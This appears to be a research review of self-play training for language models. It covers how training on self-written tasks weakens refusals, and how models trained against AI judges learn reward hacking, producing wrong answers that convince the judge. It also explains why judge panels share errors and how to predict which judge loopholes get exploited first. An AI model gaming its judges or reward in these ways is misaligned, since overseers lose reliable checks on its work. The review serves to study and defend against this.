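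Absolute Zero does not describe how its authors examined the tasks or how many they read. If one task in a thousand were harmful, a person who read 200 of them would have an 82% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The inspection makes it unlikely that harmful tasks were common, but it could have missed rare ones, and the phrase "explicitly unsafe" leaves out borderline cases.

If the tasks were harmless, something else weakened the refusals. The most obvious possible cause is training on a narrow subject, which can erode refusals no matter who wrote the tasks. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became less safe after training on benign data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) makes the same point about narrow training in general and reports that even training on secure code causes some degradation.

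As a control, Shao and colleagues collected the tasks that the model had solved correctly during self-play, together with the solutions, and trained the original model to imitate them. On what appears to be HarmBench, 52.25% of the resulting model's 400 answers were safe, compared with 63.5% after self-play and 70.5% for the original model.

The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure, rather than bad data, may be the main cause of the weaker refusals. The control shows that refusals can weaken without a reward for the proposer or any reinforcement learning. However, both methods used tasks from the same loop, so a subtle flaw in those tasks could have affected both models.

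A better control would use human-written tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with models that other groups had trained on human-curated coding problems, some of which started from the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. Running the safety benchmarks on those models would show whether self-written tasks do more damage than human-written ones. Running them on the version of Absolute Zero with an untrained proposer would show whether training the proposer matters. Until someone runs these tests, the simplest explanation for the weaker refusals is ordinary narrow training, with no special role for self-written tasks.

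The damage may also be fairly easy to repair. Shao and colleagues briefly safety-trained the smaller base model on 1,000 pairs of answers, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. They note that this did not fully restore the original 64.0%, but the gap is only five requests.

The benchmarks for the Absolute Zero models used harmful requests, so they measured whether a model helps with harm when someone asks, not whether it causes harm unprompted. The results are therefore not evidence that the models had acquired harmful aims. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* instead uses prompts that do not ask for anything harmful. It tests for "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

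### How a refusal could pass for difficulty

In an online discussion of *Absolute Zero*, one commenter suggested how self-play might produce harmful tasks. The proposer could discover that some tasks are hard because the solver finds them ethically distasteful. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance, which could lead to emergent misalignment.

The reward formula would allow this, much as the one in Multi-Agent Evolve could make a refused request look difficult. Suppose the solver gets a puzzle right in all eight attempts, so the proposer earns nothing. The proposer then adds a comment saying that the program helps to steal passwords. If the solver now refuses six times and answers correctly twice, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75 for the same puzzle. The solver also receives a penalty for refusing.

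A task that the solver always refuses would earn the proposer no reward. The reward would therefore favour tasks that the solver refuses often but not always, which are borderline for harm by the solver's own standard. This could directly cause the drift toward weaker refusals that people worry about, even if the judge had no flaws.

Absolute Zero leaves some room for harmless-looking tasks to weaken the solver's refusals. The check on modules does not cover the meaning of comments or text inside a program, and Zhao and colleagues place no restrictions on the message in induction tasks. The inspection found no sign of tasks that might do this, though. The solver would also have to refuse some coding puzzles before training could weaken its refusals, and it has little reason to refuse puzzles about lists and numbers. The risk is a conjecture, but anyone who runs the loop could test it by counting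 how often the solver refuses a task at each step.

A brief search found no study that measured how many tasks were harmful or borderline as self-play progressed, and no independent replication of the refusal tests. Zhao and colleagues tracked how complex and varied the programs were, and both rose. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used the same code to study how task difficulty changed, among other questions, but did not examine harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, but their agents saved written procedures from deliberately malicious tasks instead of training on harmless ones.

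### Why judging single tasks misses the effect

Adding a harm screen to Absolute Zero would probably not have prevented the weaker refusals. If the tasks were as harmless as they appeared, a perfect screen would have accepted them all, and the solver would have received the same training.

The effect is also hard to see in a single task. Under the gradient approximation behind *CompassPlay*, which applies to refusals too, each task makes refusals more or less likely, and the total change is roughly the sum of these effects. Most of them could be tiny.

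Absolute Zero's solver trains on 192 tasks per step, or 38,400 in 200 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the effects of single tasks average −0.05 units, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the tasks are independent, the random variation grows with the square root of the number of tasks and reaches about 196 units in either direction. The average effect grows in proportion to the number of tasks and reaches −1,920 units. A bias one-twentieth the size of the variation between single tasks would therefore become almost ten times as large as the total random variation.

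Even someone who could measure each task's effect exactly would need about 1,600 tasks before the average effect was two standard errors from zero. A judge has a harder job because it sees only a task's content, not its effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether gradients can reveal the connection between the two. It tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers that models give after training on them.

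In Absolute Zero, the shared bias might come from a missing kind of task, since every task rewards an answer and none rewards a refusal. A judge that checks tasks one at a time for harmful content has no reason to reject any of them. The safety of Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent depended heavily on a few refusals in its training data, so leaving refusals out can matter a lot.

The effect also depends on the training method, as it did with SafeTask. The same solved tasks did more damage through imitation than through self-play. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

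Testing the model during training measures the effect directly. Giving it the 400 HarmBench requests every ten steps, as Shao and colleagues did, takes about 8,000 answers over 200 steps, far fewer than the solver's attempts at training tasks. This can reveal a decline even if no one knows which tasks caused it.

The chat tests may understate the decline in refusals, because Shao and colleagues put their requests in an ordinary chat format, while Absolute Zero trains with a different prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but still gave them on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled its coding data. Absolute Zero's tasks were not insecure code, so the same may not happen there, but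 repeating the harmful requests in its training format would show whether it does.

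## A self-play experiment in which answers learned to convince the judge

The closest controlled test of training a model against a judge is Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), though it judged answers rather than tasks. Models answered school mathematics problems and trained on their own verdicts about those answers. The problems were fixed, so there was no proposer. They came with an answer key that the judge never saw, so Zhou could count how often the judge accepted a wrong answer.

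### How the experiment worked

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and mainly the model Qwen3-4B. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times each. The same model was then prompted to grade each answer, accepting or rejecting it without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely. Afterwards, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 held-out questions against the answer key.

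The solver had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solved 84% of a related set of problems when it could reason. Zhou suppressed the reasoning so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for training to make more convincing.

Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The new wrong answers were shorter than the old ones and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors rather than formatting tricks. In a control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the key instead of for winning the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then did not widen, so the judge reward caused the inflation.

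Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family. Three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none, so one run without inflation is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### A limit on how far the judge can be wrong

A judge's pass rate differs from accuracy because the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If A is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

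pass rate − A = (1 − A)f − Am

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1 − A. Before training, 20.9% of answers were correct, which put the limit at 79.1 percentage points. The gap grew from 50.7 points to 73.5, close to that limit. When the solver could reason, its starting accuracy was 83.6%, which put the limit at 16.4 points, and the gap after training was 8.6.

The bound follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could break it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The assumption that accuracy stays constant during training can fail, but it held in Zhou's short runs. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a related model on the same set of problems and let it reason. The model also judged its own answers, and its reward rose with the probability it gave to an answer being correct. Accuracy climbed from about 30% to above 90%, almost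 matching a model trained with the answer key. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The gap could be at most 10 points at 90% accuracy, but this limit rose as accuracy fell.

### A reward near 1.0 without better ideas

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. A larger model compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper on the same question, and gave a reward of 1 if the methods matched and 0 otherwise. The average reward stayed near zero until about the sixth pass through the training data, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the eleventh.

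The ideas had not improved, although the reward curve alone would have suggested they had. The researchers read the outputs that had earned full reward and found no substantive ideas. The model had learned to produce a kind of empty output that the judge wrongly credited. Unlike Zhou's judge, this one had a reference to compare with, so a reference alone does not prevent the problem.

### Panels of judges

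Zhou tested a panel of three judges from different model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three did. An answer that exploited one judge's weakness therefore also had to convince the other two. After training, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers over three runs. In the run with the lowest figure, it accepted 55%, up from 44% before training. The strictest member alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

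Training against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that wasn't used in the reward also accepted 85% of them instead of 56%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four judges and saw the same late collapse as with one judge.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is training against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

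n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation would raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, the average score of J judges has an error variance of

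Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Detecting the first, the error the judges share, requires an outside check, because if every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. A small check may be enough, since Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the questions.

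Salimi and colleagues used a different kind of panel, in which two copies of a model debate each idea and a third decides. On 177 ideas labelled by experts, precision rose from 0.85 with a single judge to 1.00, but recall fell from 0.49 to 0.30. The published rates imply that the panel accepted only about 17 ideas, and the researchers had used the same 177 to compare dozens of versions of the judge. Perfect precision on this set is therefore weak evidence about flaws that a model has yet to find. Better evidence comes from expert ratings of the trained model's ideas, which averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model, although the trained model could pick the best of ten ideas.

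### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's own remedy requires the judge to write down an answer before grading and to accept the solver's answer only if the two match. Under this rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the solver's answer. When the prompt only told the judge to recompute the solution before grading, it still accepted 72%.

A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. Zhou also ran the training loop with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The solver's accuracy also stayed flat, so independent judging stopped the inflation but did not improve the solver.

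The judge had a large advantage in this experiment because it could work the problems out and the solver could not. If one model fills both roles under equal conditions, the judge's own answers will be wrong about as often as the solver's. When Zhou used judges to select the best of 16 programs, committing to their own solution before judging helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

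### Predicting the failure before training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin showed that measurements made before training can predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. They measured how often the model wrote each of 14 known types of flawed answer and how often the judge accepted each type. Multiplying the two rates together and then by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers of that type per step.

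Suppose one flaw appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first produces about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 1.2, so the model should exploit the first one first, even though the judge is worse at catching the second. Multiplying a flaw's frequency by its acceptance rate estimates which flaw the model will exploit first, while the reweighting formula describes the mix that training would eventually reach.

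The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in only 6. However, the untrained model almost never wrote answers with these flaws, so Lyu and colleagues added such answers to its earlier training data. They tested only one small model. Their method can also rank only flaws that someone has already listed, and the plausible arithmetic errors in Zhou's experiment would be hard to list in advance.

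All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Training compared eight answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a flawed answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, and it then changes the model about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem. A proposer rewarded for difficulty would keep supplying hard problems, so it could help the solver learn to mislead a judge of answers even if all its tasks were valid.

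*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted when a model would start cheating on at least half of its attempts at coding tests. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted when this would typically happen in a larger one, with an error of 11.3%. The initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict the timing, because the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each also mattered. The method needs a reliable detector of cheating to learn from, which is difficult to build when a judge's errors look like good work.

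### Do the results apply to judges of tasks?

Zhou's explanation doesn't depend on the text being an answer, so it could also apply to a proposer trained on a judge reward, which writes tasks that a model must approve. A broken task can be as hard to recognise as a wrong solution. The flaw in R-Zero's "super-divisible" question, for example, is one overlooked divisor. The bound also applies to tasks. If a share v of tasks is valid, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed v by at most 1 − v. The gap could therefore be as large as 60.5 percentage points for R-Zero's questions in round five, but at most 5.5 for R-Quest's later rounds, in which an outside check by Li and colleagues found at least 94.5% of questions valid.

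The main reason for doubt is that Zhou's solver had almost no legitimate way to earn more reward. It had to answer the questions it was given, and it could not solve most of them without reasoning. Even training on the answer key raised its accuracy by only three points. A proposer chooses its own tasks, so if it cannot write a valid question on one subject, it can write an easier one or change the subject. But it could also move to subjects where the judge is weakest.

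In the longer run by Rentschler and Roberts, the model with its reasoning intact first became more accurate and only later learned to exploit the judge. R-Quest's proposer trained for only about 50 steps over ten rounds, which may have been too few for it to learn to exploit its judge.

Developers can also check tasks by attempting them, an option Zhou's judge did not have. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testers who saw only what the solver would see and tried to expose ambiguity, missing information and unintended shortcuts in the tasks before training. The developers still needed a second judge during training to catch answers that earned credit through shortcuts, and audits afterwards to find new kinds of shortcuts. Attempting tasks helps expose broken ones only if the grading is reliable, which R-Zero's majority votes were not. It also does not screen tasks for harm.

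The comparison is less direct because Zhou's solver trained only on the judge's approval, whereas many proposers are also rewarded for difficulty. Wei and colleagues discuss a proposer that can set a question's solve rate whatever the solver does. It could earn the maximum reward with useless tasks and never need to mislead the judge. Difficulty rewards can also let tasks the judge wrongly approves earn a higher reward than valid ones, as in the invented example earlier.

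Zhou's result is therefore good evidence that a proposer could learn to write broken tasks that convince the judge, but weak evidence of how often this happens. The risk is probably highest where valid tasks are hard to write and no program can grade the attempts.

### What a matching experiment would measure

A direct test needs tasks whose validity a program can check, with the result hidden from the judge. Small number puzzles would work, because a program can search every possible solution and confirm that there is exactly one. Researchers could train proposers on the judge's approval alone, on approval multiplied by difficulty, and on difficulty with the judge only as a filter. A control would replace the judge with the program. Researchers would record validity and difficulty separately, as Wolf and colleagues do when they define a good task.

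The most important measurement, taken before any filtering, would be the share of invalid puzzles that the judge accepts. If the proposer learned to write valid puzzles, as intended, more of its puzzles would be valid and the judge would accept no larger a share of the invalid ones than before. If it learned only to win approval, the share of valid puzzles would stay flat or fall while the judge accepted a growing share of the invalid ones. Judges from other model families could grade the same puzzles to show whether they make the same errors.

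Li and colleagues measured what share of R-Quest's new questions were valid, but not how many of the invalid ones the judge missed. Their samples were too small to measure this, because if 4% of 200 questions are invalid, only eight are. Estimating the miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 invalid questions, which at that rate means about 2,500 questions per round. The experiment would also need several runs of each version, continued well after the valid share levels off.

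For a harm screen, people would have to supply the hidden labels, based on what the solver would do, not how the task describes it. The experiment could also test a version of Zhou's remedy in which the judge first sees only the solver's steps, writes down their likely consequences, and then reads the proposer's justification. If this judge accepted fewer harmful tasks than one that read everything at once, the remedy would also work for judgments that have no single answer to match.
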